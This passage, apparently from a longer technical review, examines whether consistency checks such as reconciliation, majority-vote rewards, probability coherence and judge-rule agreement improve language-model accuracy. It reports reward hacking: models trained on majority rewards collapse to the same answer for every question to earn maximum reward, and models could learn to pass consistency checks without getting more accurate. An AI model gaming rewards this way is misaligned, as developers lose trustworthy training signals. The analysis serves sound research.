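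If a model always subtracts correctly, the error of its stated profit equals e₁ − e₂. The added term then amounts to outcome supervision with partial credit for near misses, and the full loss combines process and outcome supervision. The added term differs from outcome supervision when the stated profit does not follow from the estimates. In trace C, for example, the stated profit is correct, but the combination loss would still penalize the error of 5 in the difference between the estimates.

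Dral and colleagues can calculate how a small change in each of their network's weights would affect the combined error, because the network outputs an energy as a number. A language model writes its numbers as text, so developers would more likely train it with reinforcement learning, using a reward that falls as the combined error grows.

Researchers already train language models to predict single quantities this way. *Reinforcement Learning over Predictive Distributions for LLM Regression* (2026) bases the reward on the numbers a model writes, and scores several predictions of the same quantity together. *From Critic to Confidence* (2026) gives a reward only at the end of the trace. Neither method bases its reward on the error of a difference between two quantities, and no published language-model study appears to have done so for estimates within a trace.

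The most similar methods compare separate responses or examples. Developers often train a reward model on people's choices between two responses. The textbook *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) explains that only the difference between the two rewards matters, so people do not have to give consistent absolute ratings. An error that raises both rewards equally does not affect the comparison.

Other methods train directly on numerical differences between examples. *Pointwise or Pairwise* (2026) notes that the benefits of training on pairs have been inconsistent. In earlier studies, learning from preferences between pairs improved mathematical reasoning more than learning separate values did, but neither approach was consistently better on Atari games.

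Company accounts would be a practical first test of the combination loss for language models because they provide revenue, costs and profit for many companies. Researchers could train one model with the added term and one without, then compare them on companies left out of training. They could also test both models on the total of revenue and costs, where revenue and cost errors trained to cancel in the profit would add up.

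## What a consistency check can and cannot detect

Developers often do not know the true values of the quantities a model estimates, but do know a relation that those values satisfy. They can calculate the residual, which is the amount by which the estimates violate that relation, and either train the model to reduce it or correct the estimates afterwards. However, the residual depends on only part of the error, and errors that cancel in the relation do not affect it.

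### The visible and invisible parts of error

Suppose a small company has revenue of 50, costs of 30 and a profit of 20. A model estimates the three figures separately and gets 54, 31 and 20, so its errors are e₁ = 4, e₂ = 1 and e₃ = 0. Its estimates of revenue and costs imply a profit of 23, so the residual is −3. Because the true values satisfy the relation, they drop out of the residual and leave only the errors:

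r = y − (x₁ − x₂) = e₃ − e₁ + e₂

Someone who sees only the residual can't tell whether revenue is 3 too high, costs are 3 too low, profit is 3 too low, or several figures are wrong. The smallest errors that would explain it, measured by the sum of their squares, are 1 in revenue, −1 in costs and −1 in profit. These are the visible part of the error. Subtracting them from the actual errors leaves the invisible part, 3, 2 and 1, which contributes 1 − 3 + 2 = 0 to the residual.

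Removing the visible part of the error changes the estimates to 53, 32 and 21, the nearest set of figures that satisfies the relation. The total squared error falls from 17 to 14. But the profit estimate, which was correct, is now 1 too high, because the residual doesn't show which estimates are wrong.

Other errors can produce the same residual or none:

| Estimates of revenue, costs and profit | Errors | Residual | Nearest consistent set | Squared error before | Squared error after |
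|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 54, 31, 20 | 4, 1, 0 | −3 | 53, 32, 21 | 17 | 14 |
| 51, 29, 19 | 1, −1, −1 | −3 | 50, 30, 20 | 3 | 0 |
| 54, 34, 20 | 4, 4, 0 | 0 | unchanged | 32 | 32 |
| 54, 30, 24 | 4, 0, 4 | 0 | unchanged | 32 | 32 |

The top two rows have the same residual, but the correction removes all the error in one and less than a fifth in the other. The last two rows have the largest errors but would pass any consistency check. The profit is right in one of them and 20 percent too high in the other.

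If the errors in the three estimates are independent and typically the same size, the one relation among the estimates exposes a third of the squared error on average. With k independent linear relations among n estimates, the share is k/n, so adding a relation exposes more of the error only if it does not follow from the others.

Penalizing the residual during training does not push the model to reduce the part of the error that the check cannot detect. The model could also bring the residual to zero by answering 0 to all three questions.

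### Why the correction cannot increase the total error

Sets of three numbers correspond to points in space, and the sets that satisfy the relation form a flat plane. Let x be the model's estimates, t the true values and p the point on the plane nearest to x. The line from x to p meets the plane at a right angle. Since t is also on the plane, the line from p to t lies within it, and the three points form a right triangle. By Pythagoras' theorem,

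|x − t|² = |x − p|² + |p − t|²

The left side is the original squared error, and the last term is the squared error after the correction. The correction reduces the squared error by |x − p|², which in this example is r²/3, or 3. We can calculate this reduction without knowing the true values, but we would need them to calculate the error that remains. *Optimal Forecast Reconciliation with Uncertainty Quantification* (2024) derives the same split for large sets of related forecasts.

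The proof holds only if the true values satisfy the relation. If the company also earned 3 in interest, its profit would be 23, and correct estimates of 50, 30 and 23 would have a residual of 3. The correction would change them to 51, 29 and 22, making all three wrong.

The relation must also be linear. Suppose a company has revenue of 100 from selling 20 units at a price of 5, and a model estimates 12 units at a price of 12. The nearest pair whose product is 100 is 10 and 10. Moving to it raises the squared error from 113 to 125, because the consistent pairs lie on a curve and the true pair is farther along it. *Nonlinear reconciliation* (2025) proves that such corrections reduce error under certain conditions, but in its simulations those conditions held for only some predictions, and for fewer where the curve was sharp. *Forecast reconciliation with non-linear constraints* (2025) instead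 finds a region of true values for which the correction is sure to help.

### Forecast reconciliation

Statisticians developed these corrections for forecasts that have to add up, such as tourist numbers for a country and its regions. In *Properties of point forecast reconciliation approaches*, Wickramasuriya (2021) describes two older methods. One forecasts only the smallest parts and adds them up, and the other forecasts only the total and divides it among the parts. In 2011, Hyndman and colleagues proposed forecasting every quantity separately and then adjusting all the forecasts together. The simplest version moves the forecasts to the nearest consistent set, as in the example above.

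That version treats every estimate as equally reliable. Wickramasuriya, Athanasopoulos and Hyndman (2019), in *Optimal forecast reconciliation for hierarchical and grouped time series through trace minimization*, use the full error covariance instead, in a method known as MinT. With one relation, the corrected estimates are

x − Kn · r / (nᵀKn)

Here K is the covariance matrix of the errors, and n lists the coefficients of the estimates in the residual (−1, 1 and 1 in the example). The formula corrects each estimate in proportion to the covariance between its error and the residual.

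*A Forecast Combination Framework for Hierarchical and Grouped Time Series Reconciliation* (2026) proves that MinT is equivalent to taking the best weighted average of different estimates of the same quantity. The model estimated revenue directly as 54, while its estimates of costs and profit imply 31 + 20 = 51. The simple correction gives the direct estimate two-thirds of the weight, which produces 53. If the errors are independent, with a variance of 16 for revenue and 1 each for costs and profit, MinT gives the direct estimate only one-ninth of the weight. The corrected figures are then 51.3 for revenue, 31.2 for costs and 20.2 for profit, and the total squared error falls from 17 to 3.2.

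The weights can also make a particular case worse. If profit had the variance of 16, MinT would apply most of the correction to profit, the one figure that was right, and the squared error would rise to 23.2. Wickramasuriya shows that MinT has the lowest expected squared error of any linear correction that keeps unbiased forecasts unbiased, whereas the simple correction never increases the total squared error in any single case. In *Forecast reconciliation*, Panagiotelis, Athanasopoulos and colleagues (2021) prove that weighted corrections have a similar case-by-case guarantee when error is measured with matching weights.

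Choosing the weights usually requires forecasts whose outcomes are already known, because K describes the forecasts' errors. MinT also assumes that the forecasts are unbiased. For Australian tourism, Panagiotelis and colleagues got the best results by correcting known biases before reconciling the forecasts.

Even ideal weights cannot correct much when the check misses most of the error. In the earlier example with revenue of 1,000 and costs of 980, the typical errors were 20 and 19.6. Given the exact profit, the best correction reduces both to 14 if the errors are independent, but only to 19.5 if their correlation is 0.95. A high correlation makes the profit calculated from the two estimates more accurate, but it also makes the errors in those estimates harder to detect by checking against the profit.

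### Agreement between repeated answers

When developers don't know any relation between different quantities, they can ask a model the same question many times. The answers should all be equal, so if they differ, at least one is wrong. For numerical answers, replacing each one with their average gives the nearest consistent set. This removes the differences, but the check can't detect an error that all the answers share.

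Fermi problems are a good test because their answers are rough estimates of quantities that are impractical to measure. *How Much Coffee Was Consumed During EMNLP 2019?* (Kalyan, Kumar and colleagues, 2021) collects hundreds of them with worked solutions. One problem is to estimate how many liters of water a school uses in a week, and its solution multiplies 7 days by 18 liters per student and 516 students.

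Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, put 529 of these problems to 15 open models and collected 2.51 million answers. They measured errors in orders of magnitude, so an answer ten times too large has an error of 1. The expected squared error of the average of N independent answers is

μ² + A + B/N

where μ is the model's average error over all questions, A is the variance of its average error from question to question, and B is the variance of repeated answers to one question. More answers reduce only the last term. For the median model, A made up 90.6 percent of A + B, so 30 answers were worth about 1.1 independent ones.

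Averaging 30 answers reduced the typical model's error by 1.7 percent. If the answers had been unbiased on each question, the reduction would have been 74 to 79 percent. All 15 models tended to overestimate small quantities and underestimate large ones, but this pattern explained only about a sixth of A. Each model also made errors specific to each question.

Different models shared many of those errors. After removing the tendency toward middling answers, Fortuna and Bertalanič found correlations of 0.60 to 0.69 between different models' average errors on the same questions. Combining five models of similar accuracy reduced the error by 6.6 percent compared with averaging each model's own answers. But none of the 4,928 combinations they tried was significantly better than repeated answers from the most accurate model.

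Discussion made the models agree without making them much more accurate. In teams of five copies of one model, each copy saw the others' answers and could revise its own over two further rounds. The spread of answers fell by 93 percent, while the error shared within each team hardly changed. The teams' average error fell from 2.25 to 2.23 orders of magnitude, and models that revised without seeing other answers improved at least as much. A software fault showed other answers incorrectly to some models, but excluding the affected teams did not change this result.

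Fortuna and Bertalanič also tested whether exact arithmetic would help by having models list the factors in a problem and a program multiply them. The average error rose by 0.54 orders of magnitude, and the share of answers wrong by more than a factor of 100 rose from 51.5 to 66.9 percent. The program multiplied correctly, but the models had chosen or estimated the factors badly, and nothing limited how far the product could be from the truth.

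These results come from models with 3 to 72 billion parameters that answered without an extended reasoning mode. Averaging repeated answers helps more when they vary widely. On a set of 15 questions about counting objects in containers, averaging reduced one model's error by 21.7 percent.

### Whether an answer survives a second attempt

Agreement is still useful evidence of correctness when correct answers recur more often than wrong ones. In *Reliable Chain-of-Thought via Prefix Consistency* (2026), Iwase, Ichihara and colleagues tested this by cutting off each trace three-quarters of the way through and having the model write a new ending. In all 20 combinations of five reasoning models and four mathematics and science tests, the model reproduced correct answers more often than wrong ones.

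| Model and test | Correct answers reproduced | Wrong answers reproduced |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B, FrontierScience-Olympiad | 66.0% | 22.3% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, AIME 2025 | 95.5% | 61.7% |
| Nemotron2-9B, FrontierScience-Olympiad | 45.0% | 37.5% |

The strength of this evidence depends on both rates. Suppose a model's answers to a question are right half the time. An answer that recurs is then right 75 percent of the time with the rates in the top row, but only 61 percent of the time with those for AIME 2025, even though correct answers recur more reliably there. Wrong answers probably recur so often partly because any mistake in the part of the trace that the researchers kept carries over into the new ending.

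Iwase and colleagues used this difference to give more weight to answers that recur. Suppose a question has one correct and one wrong answer, and the model reproduces them at rates r_C and r_W. With enough attempts, the weighted vote chooses the correct answer if its share of first attempts exceeds

r_W / (r_C + r_W)

With the rates in the top row, that threshold is 25 percent, whereas an ordinary vote requires more than half. In practice, the weighted vote nearly matched the accuracy of ordinary voting with a median of 4.6 times fewer tokens (the pieces of text that a model reads and writes). But it can't choose an answer that never appears, and it can favor a wrong answer that recurs more often than the correct one.

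### Reward models and coherent solutions

Learned scorers can also give high scores to coherent solutions without checking them against the question. In *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality*, Xu, Dong and colleagues (2025) had reward models choose among several solutions after either removing the question or pairing each solution with a question from another problem. The table gives average accuracy on four mathematics tests.

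| Reward model | No selection | Question included | Question removed | Wrong question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork 1.5B | 64.4% | 66.5% | 66.1% | 65.4% |
| Skywork 7B | 64.4% | 67.4% | 67.2% | 64.7% |
| Llama 8B, outcome | 24.8% | 35.2% | 32.2% | 24.0% |
| Llama 8B, process | 24.8% | 33.0% | 31.1% | 23.2% |

The Skywork models chose among 16 solutions and the Llama models among eight. Removing the question preserved at least 70 percent of the benefit of selection in every row, while substituting the wrong question removed at least half of it. The scorers therefore respond to a conflict between question and solution, but they can provide most of the benefit from the solution alone.

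Xu and colleagues conclude that these models mainly assess coherence. Removing the question may also lose little information because a solution often repeats the question's important numbers. The scorers do use the question's numbers when the question is included. Replacing those numbers with random values changed the smaller Skywork model's scores more than removing the question did. All four scorers are small models from 2024, so newer ones may depend more on the question.

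### Majority agreement as a reward

Some researchers use agreement as a training reward when they have no correct answers. In *TTRL*, Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025) had a model answer each question 64 times and took the most common answer as the label. They trained the model on 32 of these attempts, giving each a reward of 1 if it matched the label and 0 otherwise. They used the test questions for training, but without the answers.

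For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, accuracy rose from 12.9 to 40.2 percent on AIME 2024 and from 46.7 to 83.4 percent on a set of 500 MATH problems. Accuracy fell from 29.1 to 27.7 percent on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science. The trained models could also do better than a majority vote among the original model's answers, because the labels improved as the model did.

Even when a label is wrong, many attempts can still receive the correct reward. Suppose the label is the most common answer, a wrong one given by 25 percent of attempts, while 20 percent give the correct answer and 55 percent give various other wrong answers. The 55 percent still correctly receive a reward of 0. *TRUER* (2026) warns that this can make the rewards look more reliable than they are. Late in one training run, 82 percent of the remaining reward errors were rewards for wrong answers, the kind of error that reinforces mistakes.

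The effect of wrong labels also depends on whether they push the model in the same direction on many questions. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026) reports that randomly reversing up to 30 percent of correct labels left the overall direction of training intact, because the errors tended to cancel across questions. Reversing the same share according to a shared rule destroyed that direction. Training on correct answers still gave better final results than rewarding the majority answer.

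Collecting more attempts can fix only some wrong labels. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) separates cases where the model's most likely answer is wrong from cases where a limited sample happens to produce a different majority. More attempts help when the limited sample is the problem, but when the model's most likely answer is wrong, they only make the wrong label more certain.

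In *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization*, Qiu, Ismail and colleagues (2026) offer a theory of when a model can improve without outside feedback. They define coherence as the joint probability of a model's answers to many questions, so that each answer should be likely given the others. They prove that favoring coherent answers gives the best worst-case guarantee of its type when the original model closely approximates the process that generates correct answers. The useful information therefore comes from the model's earlier training. The proof also assumes that developers have some correct labels, and the extension to training without any is a conjecture.

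Majority rewards can eventually make a model much worse. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on three sets of mathematics problems and tested it on other problems. At its best, the model was about twice as accurate as before training, and on two of the sets it matched the peak accuracy of a model trained on correct answers. On the third set, accuracy began to fall after about 400 to 600 training steps, while the reward rose sharply. The model had learned to write nearly random text followed by almost the same final answer to every question, which earns the maximum reward because identical answers always match the majority.

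A collapsed model may still reason correctly before giving its fixed answer. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) describes a model that answered 0 to two unrelated science problems and received full reward for both. Its traces contained the correct answers, which were 68.4 grams of sucrose and a formula for a wheel's maximum speed. A check that compares each answer with its own trace could detect this mismatch, unlike one that only compares final answers across attempts. Similarly, *Co-rewarding* (2025) found that models whose mathematics training had collapsed in this way performed about as well as before on coding and general knowledge tests.

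The training method can speed up the collapse. GRPO, a common form of reinforcement learning, divides each attempt's distance from the average reward by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. If a share m of the attempts match the majority, each of them gets an adjustment of √((1 − m)/m), and each of the others gets −√(m/(1 − m)). When 31 of 32 attempts agree, these are 0.18 and −5.6, so the method strongly discourages the one different answer, even if it is correct. *JURY-RL* (2026) shows that this pushes the model toward a single answer as agreement grows.

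Both remedies for collapse use information from outside the vote. Shafayat and colleagues recommend stopping training when accuracy peaks on a small set of problems with known answers. *JURY-RL* uses the vote only to propose an answer and relies on a formal proof to confirm it.

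## Training probabilities to obey the relations between them

Voting compares answers to one question, so a model can pass this check by always giving the same answer. Probabilities allow a broader check because the rules of probability connect the answers to different questions, whatever the facts are. Training models to satisfy these rules has made them much more consistent. The evidence that it also makes them more accurate is weaker, partly because the most successful methods also train on known answers.

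### The relations and how to measure violations

| Relation | What the probabilities must satisfy | Example of a violation |
|---|---|---|
| Complement | P(A) + P(not A) = 1 | 0.5 that a candidate wins, 0.6 that she does not |
| Additivity, if A and B exclude each other | P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B) | 0.3 for red, 0.2 for blue, 0.4 for "red or blue" |
| Monotonicity, if A implies B | P(A) ≤ P(B) | 0.4 that she wins by 5 points or more, 0.3 that she wins by 1 or more |
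| Conditional probability | P(A) × P(B given A) = P(A and B) | 0.5 and 0.4 on the left, 0.3 on the right |
| Total probability | P(A) = P(B) × P(A given B) + P(not B) × P(A given not B) | 0.60 when asked directly, 0.78 from the parts |

The simplest measure of a violation is the gap between the two sides. For questions with several options, Noh and colleagues add up the gaps for all the options and halve the total, which gives the share of probability that would have to move to restore additivity.

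*Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir et al., 2024) points out that such gaps are hard to compare. If a model gives an event and its complement probabilities of 0.5 and 0.6, they sum to 1.1, which is off by 0.1. Probabilities of 0.89 and 0.01 sum to 0.9, which is also off by 0.1. But the second pair implies that the complement has a chance of either 11 percent or 1 percent, a much larger relative disagreement than in the first pair.

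Betting provides a common unit for measuring inconsistency. Suppose exactly one of two parties must win an election, and a forecaster gives each a 0.6 chance. For each party, the forecaster will buy or sell tickets at 60 cents that pay $1 if that party wins. A bettor who sells the forecaster half a ticket on each party collects 60 cents and pays out 50 cents, whoever wins. A set of bets that guarantees a profit in this way is called a Dutch book. The mathematician Bruno de Finetti proved that a set of probabilities allows no Dutch book if and only if it obeys the rules of probability. *Revealed Rationality* (Andrews, 2026) measures inconsistency by the largest guaranteed profit per ticket traded, which is 10 cents here. Linear programming, a standard optimization method, finds this profit for any finite set of events and so tests all the relations between their probabilities at once.

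The arbitrage metric of Paleka and colleagues uses a different payoff. A trader may change the forecaster's probability for an event from p to p′. The trader then gains log p′ − log p if the event happens and log(1 − p′) − log(1 − p) if it does not. Moving both parties from 0.6 to 0.5 loses 0.18 on the party that wins and gains 0.22 on the party that loses, for a certain profit of 0.04. The metric is the largest profit that a trader can guarantee in this way. For an event with probability a and a complement with probability b, it equals

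−2 log(√(a(1 − b)) + √((1 − a)b))

This gives 0.01 for the pair 0.5 and 0.6, and Paleka and colleagues use that value as their threshold for a failed check. It gives 0.057 for the pair 0.89 and 0.01.

### What tests of current models found

Current models still break even the simplest relations. In *Beyond Calibration*, Li, He and Li (2026) tested two models on 160 items that each have exactly one of three labels. In most items, the task is to say whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. For each label, they asked separately whether it applied and whether it did not. One model was TypeSafe's Jev, a model that returns probabilities instead of text. The other was Qwen3.8-27B, a language model that answered without extended reasoning. They took Qwen's probabilities both from the chance that its first word would be "yes" and from figures that it wrote out.

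| Source of the probabilities | Average gap from 1 | Average of the sum minus 1 | Pairs with the same answer to a statement and its negation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jev | 0.064 | +0.054 | 6.7% |
| Qwen3.8-27B, first word | 0.293 | −0.264 | 41.7% |
| Qwen3.8-27B, written figures | 0.122 | +0.054 | 11.9% |

The two methods gave errors in opposite directions for the same model, so part of the inconsistency comes from the method of extracting the probabilities. With the first-word method, Qwen gave "the label is entailment" an average probability of 0.11 and "the label is not entailment" only 0.42. Jev's gap was about five times what random variation between repeated calls would produce.

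Jev did worse on additivity. When asked about each of the three labels separately, it gave probabilities that added up to 1.14 on average. Exactly one label applies to each item, so the average probability per label has to be a third, but Jev's was 0.38. Its probabilities were therefore inaccurate as well as inconsistent, and Li and colleagues could find this error without knowing the right label for any item. Testing the accuracy of Jev's multiple-choice answers would have missed it, because the probabilities in those answers always add up to 1.

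Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, asked language models for the probabilities of events constructed from stock returns and computed the largest profit a bettor could guarantee by betting against those probabilities. This profit, which measures how inconsistent the probabilities are, was larger when the events had more complicated logical relations, and irrelevant details in the question could increase it tenfold.

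Potash, whose average residuals for total probability appear earlier, found a similar pattern in seven recent models. The models' probabilities for the possible states of an unknown, such as which of three faults a pump has, added up to almost exactly 1. When the question supplied every number and needed only a short calculation, no model's average residual exceeded 0.055 in log-odds. The residuals were much larger when the evidence was verbal and the claim combined several parts, ranging from 0.16 for GPT-6.1 Sol to 0.80 for Claude Haiku 5.5.

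Longer reasoning did not make the models more consistent. The two most consistent models used 400 to 500 tokens per answer, while DeepSeek V4-Pro used 16,900 and came third. Potash also compared different wordings of the same question, and the wordings that led to more reasoning gave neither larger nor smaller residuals.

### Whether inconsistency predicts error

In each of the seven models, questions with larger residuals had less accurate direct answers. The rank correlation between residual size and error ranged from 0.40 to 0.62. The average error of direct answers was 2.2 to 4.8 times as large when the residual was above 0.5 as when it was at most 0.1.

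This relation is partly automatic, because if the direct answer and the answer implied by the parts are far apart, at least one must be far from the truth. In log-odds, the two errors must add up to at least the size of the residual. A large residual is therefore a reliable sign of error, but a small one doesn't guarantee accuracy.

The models differed in which of the two answers was usually closer to the truth. When the residual was above 0.5, the implied answer was closer 64 percent of the time for Gemini 3.8 Flash but only 28 percent of the time for Claude Haiku 5.5. Training the direct answer to match the implied one would therefore tend to improve Gemini's inconsistent answers and make Haiku's worse.

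### How CORE trains for additivity

CORE, the training method of Noh and colleagues, settles the same issue by building a single target. One question in their data asks how many curtains an image shows and offers 0, 1, 2 or 3 as options. CORE presents this question with the options in two orders and in regrouped forms, which can merge two options into "2 or 1", sort all the options into groups, drop one option, or add an option from an unrelated question.

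The target is a probability for each original option. It gives 70 percent of the weight to the answers of the untrained model, which stays frozen, and 30 percent to the label, which puts almost all its probability on the correct option. Suppose the frozen model leans toward the right answer, 1, without being sure:

| Option | Frozen model | Label | Target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 0.0125 | 0.074 |
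| 1 | 0.40 | 0.9625 | 0.569 |
| 2 | 0.30 | 0.0125 | 0.214 |
| 3 | 0.20 | 0.0125 | 0.144 |

Each regrouped question gets a target calculated from these figures. The target for "2 or 1" is 0.214 + 0.569, or 0.78. If a question drops an option, the remaining probabilities are scaled up to add to 1. An unrelated option gets a probability close to 0. The targets for merged and sorted options all come from one distribution, so a model that matched them would satisfy additivity exactly on the training questions.

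The model then samples 16 answers to each question. If p(a) is its current probability for an answer a and q(a) is the target, that answer earns the reward

r = log q(a) − log p(a)

If the model gives "2 or 1" a probability of 0.50, the reward is log(0.78/0.50) = 0.45, and training makes that answer more likely. If the model gives "3" a probability of 0.30, the reward is log(0.144/0.30) = −0.74, and training makes that answer less likely. The average reward reaches its maximum of zero only when every probability equals its target.

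In a pilot study, Noh and colleagues rewarded log q(a) alone. This failed because, without the second term, a model gets the highest average reward by always choosing the answer with the highest target. In the curtain example, a model that matched the targets would get an average reward of −0.66, while one that always chose "2 or 1" would get −0.25. Merged options tend to have high targets because they combine several possibilities, so the model learned to favor them even when they were wrong. Merged options without the correct answer received 0.66 times the combined probability of their parts before training, and 3.7 to 5.2 times that combined probability after training with the pilot reward.

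Training directly on the full set of probabilities, without sampling, gave almost the same violation as the log-ratio reward. Most of the improvement therefore comes from giving all versions of a question one shared target, and the method used to reach that target matters much less.

### What CORE did for accuracy

The table compares ways of training the smallest model. Accuracy on all questions includes regrouped ones, and the violation is in percentage points.

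| Training | Accuracy, all questions | Accuracy, original questions | Violation of additivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60.8% | 59.6% | 14.8 |
| Labels, original questions | 66.6% | 67.1% | 19.3 |
| Labels, regrouped questions too | 69.3% | 67.7% | 10.4 |
| CORE | 67.1% | 64.6% | 5.8 |
| CORE, target from the frozen model only | 64.3% | – | 5.5 |
| CORE, target from the label only | 68.2% | – | 11.8 |

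Unlike ordinary training on labels, CORE improved both accuracy and consistency. But its target includes the label, so its gain in accuracy doesn't show that training for consistency alone would help. On the original questions, CORE was 2.5 points less accurate than ordinary training. Adding the regrouped questions to ordinary training also gave higher accuracy than CORE, though with nearly twice the consistency violation.

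The version without labels is a better test of consistency, and its accuracy still rose by 3.5 points. However, that figure includes the regrouped questions. Some of the gain probably comes from the model giving "2 or 1" its proper share of probability, and so choosing that answer more often when it is correct, without learning anything new about the image.

Another test supports the same conclusion, because consistency carried over to new questions much better than accuracy did. When Noh and colleagues trained with CORE on a separate set of everyday images and questions, the violation on the original test fell to 8.3 points, but accuracy rose only to 62.2 percent.

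Limiting the overconfidence that comes with ordinary label training kept the violation from growing but barely reduced it. Label training with a penalty for moving away from the frozen model's probabilities reached 66.8 percent accuracy and a violation of 14.4 points.

After training with CORE, the average probability of the model's top answer was 63.8 percent, almost the same as before, so the model did not become consistent just by becoming vague, which would be an easy way to satisfy additivity. The method also worked on four larger models, up to 26 billion parameters, with violations of 4.1 to 5.8 points. It was less effective, with a violation of 11.7 points, when a merged option was written with a slash ("2 / 1"), a form absent from training. The results may be somewhat optimistic because the researchers chose CORE's settings using the same questions they used to measure its performance.

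### Which judgment should yield

CORE mostly adjusts the answers to regrouped questions to fit the frozen model's answers to the original ones. This is reasonable if the original answers are better, but additivity alone does not require it. The choice of which answers to adjust matters more when a model judges whether something breaks a set of rules, since people may disagree about which verdict is right.

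*Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters* (Liao, Nadeem and colleagues, 2026) tested six models as judges of 500 conversations, using 57 rules simplified from OpenAI's published rules for its own models. Each model judged every conversation against the whole rulebook and, in separate calls, against each rule. The possible verdicts were "yes" (a violation), "no" and "unsure". If breaking any rule counts as breaking the rulebook, the verdict on the whole rulebook should equal the most severe verdict on a single rule.

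In one conversation, a user asked whether melatonin was safe for a 10-year-old, and an assistant replied that it generally was and suggested trying it for a few weeks. Claude Haiku 5.5 found a violation when given only the rule against giving regulated advice, but none when given the whole rulebook.

Such conflicts were common, and the models were nearly always more lenient when judging the whole rulebook. The verdicts conflicted in roughly 10 to 30 percent of conversations with two rules and 40 to 80 percent with all 57. When the models had to list a verdict for each rule before judging the whole, the final verdict almost always matched the list, so they were able to combine their verdicts. But the listed verdicts differed from those the same model gave when it saw each rule alone. A consistency check within a single response would therefore have found almost no conflicts.

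Liao and colleagues then trained one judge, Gemma-4-31B, to make its verdict on the whole rulebook agree with its verdicts on single rules. They recorded two verdicts from the untrained model on each rule and used them to estimate the probability of each combined verdict. During training, a verdict on the whole rulebook earned a reward equal to its estimated probability. They also added rewards for formatting and a penalty to discourage the model from changing its single-rule verdicts instead.

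On conversations held out of training, the share with conflicting verdicts fell from 70.9 to 37.5 percent. As intended, training changed more of the verdicts on the whole rulebook (36.4 percent) than of those on single rules (3.7 percent). The model's reasoning about the whole rulebook also grew from an average of 1,600 tokens to 2,200.

Liao and colleagues say that training the single-rule verdicts to match the verdict on the whole set would be "equally valid". There are reasons for either choice. A model that reads 57 rules at once may overlook one, and the longer reasoning after training fits that explanation. But a model, like a court reading a law as a whole, can also judge better when it sees the other rules, as when a rule to be thorough limits what a rule to be concise requires.

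Taking the most severe of many verdicts also increases false alarms. If a judge wrongly reported a violation of each rule 2 percent of the time, independently, it would report at least one violation in 68 percent of harmless conversations. Training the overall verdict to match the most severe one would make the judge consistent but far too strict. The experiment cannot show whether this happened, because the rules leave room for interpretation and the conversations have no agreed correct verdicts.

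Developers can reduce the conflict by deciding beforehand which rule takes priority. Liao and colleagues had a model rewrite the rulebook to make it less ambiguous, and the two best versions added explicit priorities and exemptions. With the same untrained judge, these versions resolved the conflict in 17.8 and 21.4 percent of held-out conversations and created one in 4.0 percent. The researchers argue that the people who write the rules should make these decisions, because otherwise the judge makes them without anyone noticing.

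### Consistency and accuracy in forecasting

Forecasts can eventually be checked against outcomes, so they allow a direct test of whether consistency improves accuracy. Paleka and colleagues tested forecasters built on eight language models from 2024, with and without written reasoning. They used ten relations and two sets of questions, one from prediction markets and one generated from news articles. They measured accuracy with the Brier score, the average squared difference between a probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if not).

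More consistent forecasters tended to be more accurate. The table gives the correlation between the arbitrage metric and the Brier score across forecasters. Lower is better for both, so a positive correlation means that consistency and accuracy go together.

| Relation checked | Market questions | News questions |
|---|---|---|
| Complement | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| Conditional probability | 0.92 | 0.71 |
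| Total probability | 0.20 | −0.11 |
| All ten relations | 0.62 | 0.49 |

Some of this correlation arises because stronger models are better at both tasks. Errors on a general knowledge test also correlated with the Brier score, at 0.55 for the market questions and 0.38 for the news questions. The weak result for total probability is compatible with Potash, who compared questions within one model rather than different models. A second measure of inconsistency, based on how far the forecasts fell from those of a consistent forecaster with random error, gave a correlation of 0.77 for total probability on market questions, so the correlations also depend heavily on the measure.

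Paleka and colleagues then tried to improve a forecaster by enforcing consistency. Their system, ArbitrageForecaster, generates related questions, has GPT-4o mini forecast each one, and replaces the forecasts with the probabilities that a trader would choose to guarantee the largest profit. If the model gives an event a probability of 0.5 and its complement 0.6, which implies 0.4 for the event, the system answers about 0.45. It can repeat the process on its own corrected forecasts.

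The corrected forecasts were more consistent on the relation the system enforced, and repeating the correction increased that consistency further. But they were not reliably more consistent on other relations, nor were they reliably more accurate. Paleka and colleagues warn that a model trained on such checks could learn to pass them without forecasting better. For example, a forecaster that answers 50 percent to everything satisfies the complement and total probability relations.

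A later paper, *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (Yuan, Alur and colleagues, 2026), did improve accuracy, by giving the system more than the probabilities. The researchers started with forecasts from GPT-5.1, which could search the news. For each question, another model wrote the complement, along with a set of alternatives covering all possible outcomes and a chain of events in which each implied the next. GPT-5.1 forecast all of these separately. The researchers then trained a smaller model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, to read the forecasts and the reasoning behind them and produce a revised set.

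The training loss gave about equal weight to three terms: the Brier score on the original questions, a penalty for violating the relations, and a penalty for departing from GPT-5.1's forecasts. The table compares the result with other methods on questions released after the training period.

| Method | Change in Brier score | Change in complement and additivity violations |
|---|---|---|
| Trained model | −9.3% | −86% |
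| Average of ten GPT-5.1 forecasts | −6.6% | −42% |
| Nearest consistent set of forecasts | −2.8% | −100% |
| Language model without this training | +4.0% | −100% |

The last two methods made the forecasts perfectly consistent, but one reduced accuracy and the other improved it only slightly, as adjusting forecasts to the nearest consistent set often does. Averaging ten forecasts improved accuracy more than either method, though it left more than half of the inconsistency. When Yuan and colleagues removed the written reasoning from the trained model's input, its improvement in the Brier score fell from 9.3 to 2.7 percent, so much of the benefit seems to come from evidence that GPT-5.1 found while answering the related questions. As with CORE, the training also used known outcomes, so the result does not isolate the effect of consistency.

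Training for accuracy can improve consistency without targeting it. Andrews reports that Chandak and colleagues (2025) trained a forecaster on outcomes by reinforcement learning and reduced its violations on the consistency checks of Paleka and colleagues. Ordinary label training had the opposite effect in the experiments with CORE, so the effect depends on the method or the task.

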